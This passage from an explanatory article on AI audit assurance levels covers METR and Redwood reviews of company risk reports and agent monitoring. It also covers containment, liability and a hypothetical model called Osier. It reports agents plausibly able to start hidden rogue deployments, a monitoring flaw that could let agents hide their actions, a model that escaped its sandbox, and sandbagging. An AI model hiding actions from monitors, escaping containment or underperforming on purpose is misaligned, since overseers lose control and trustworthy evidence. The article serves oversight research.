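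In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-3 is at least very difficult to achieve and that AAL-4 is infeasible. They think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary for the most serious purposes, such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

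The levels mainly measure how well an audit would withstand mistakes or dishonesty by the company. The experiments with planted secrets concern a different problem, because a developer can be completely open with its auditors and still not know what its model would do. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to look for sandbagging, and AAL-3 auditors would study the model's inner workings thoroughly. But even at AAL-3, the best available methods of making models safe would still have unknown weaknesses, so an auditor who knows everything Larkfield knows about Osier may still know too little.

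### How close audits came in 2026

No published audit appears to have been rated AAL-2 or higher, but several of METR's projects went beyond AAL-1 in some respects and show what the higher levels would add.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

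The assessment covered one month, and METR acknowledges its weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. An AAL-2 auditor would have stronger protections for its independence.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but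 the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

This short audit covered one safeguard and gave no assurance about the rest of OpenAI. The auditors had deeper access than most evaluators get, and they found faults that no customer could have found.

METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic lasted longer, about 11 weeks, and METR could also read a private version of the company's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early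 warning threshold.

This work came close to AAL-2 in length and access, but METR was answering a narrow set of questions about the speed of research. In a full AAL-2 audit, the auditors would also repeat a sample of the company's safety tests, check that the models they examined were the ones in use, and interview staff in departments such as security and policy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's redactions also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

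Other reviews in 2026 relied much more on the company's own account. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's documents can't discover what the documents leave out, but they can still expose a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

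The access that six METR staff received at Anthropic in October could support longer and broader audits. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and that their findings should be treated as pilot results. The team also can't see the model architecture, so even a long stay on these terms would fall short of AAL-3.

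### If high assurance is out of reach

A regulator who wants AAL-3 or AAL-4 confidence before approving Osier can't get it yet. The regulator could accept a more limited audit, refuse approval until better methods exist, or allow the release and rely on containment and liability to limit any harm.

Brundage and colleagues favour starting with limited audits and improving them. Lowering the chance of danger from 10% to 7.2% has some value, and the same audit may also find careless security or an ignored safety procedure. But officials or customers might treat 7.2% as zero.

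Limited audits are most convincing when a model is clearly incapable of the feared behavior. METR based its reassurance about rogue deployments on what the agents could not yet do, and an auditor can support such a claim without knowing how a model would behave in every situation. But the claim becomes outdated as models improve, and in the same report METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

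The case for refusing approval is that the developer should bear the burden of proof when a mistake could kill millions of people. Suppose the regulator starts from a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and wants that chance below 1% before approving it. The audit would have to detect at least 91% of dangerous models, even if it raised no false alarms, but the best tool in *AuditBench* found 58% of the planted behaviours. Under this rule, Osier and the 900 harmless models in every 1,000 would have to wait.

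Supporters can answer that the delay would give developers a strong reason to pay for better methods. But the power to refuse releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, so the regulator would also need power over training and internal use.

Containment limits what a model can do even if it is dangerous, for instance by cutting off its internet access, monitoring its actions and keeping a reliable way to stop it. If Osier has a 7.2% chance of being dangerous after its audit and containment would fail one time in ten, the chance that Osier is dangerous and containment fails is 0.72%, assuming the two are unrelated. But the models most likely to be dangerous may also be the best at getting around barriers, so the true figure could be much closer to 7.2%.

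Auditors can test containment directly, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Gradual release also produces evidence that tests can't, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. But that model got out of its sandbox, so a contained trial carries some of the risk it is meant to measure.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to keep preventing harm after they pass an audit, but it works best for harms that a company can afford. A catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the lower limit for a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, would cost 2,500 times Larkfield's annual revenue. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it no further financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Courts also can't compensate people who have died.

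A regulator can require different levels of assurance for different uses of a model, and should demand more when a mistake could do more harm or the model would be harder to stop. A limited audit might be enough to let Osier answer customers' questions behind its filter, but not to let it run unattended on Larkfield's research computers.

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the debate should start with audits and approvals. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to first produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. Anthropic's redactions show that publishing this evidence will be hard.

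Evidence about the auditors' methods would be easier to publish than a developer's secrets. Before auditing Osier, a team could test its methods on a mixture of harmless models and models with planted faults, and report how many of each it flagged. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, so the measured detection rate would be only a rough guide. But readers could use it in the calculation instead of choosing between guesses such as 80% and 30%.
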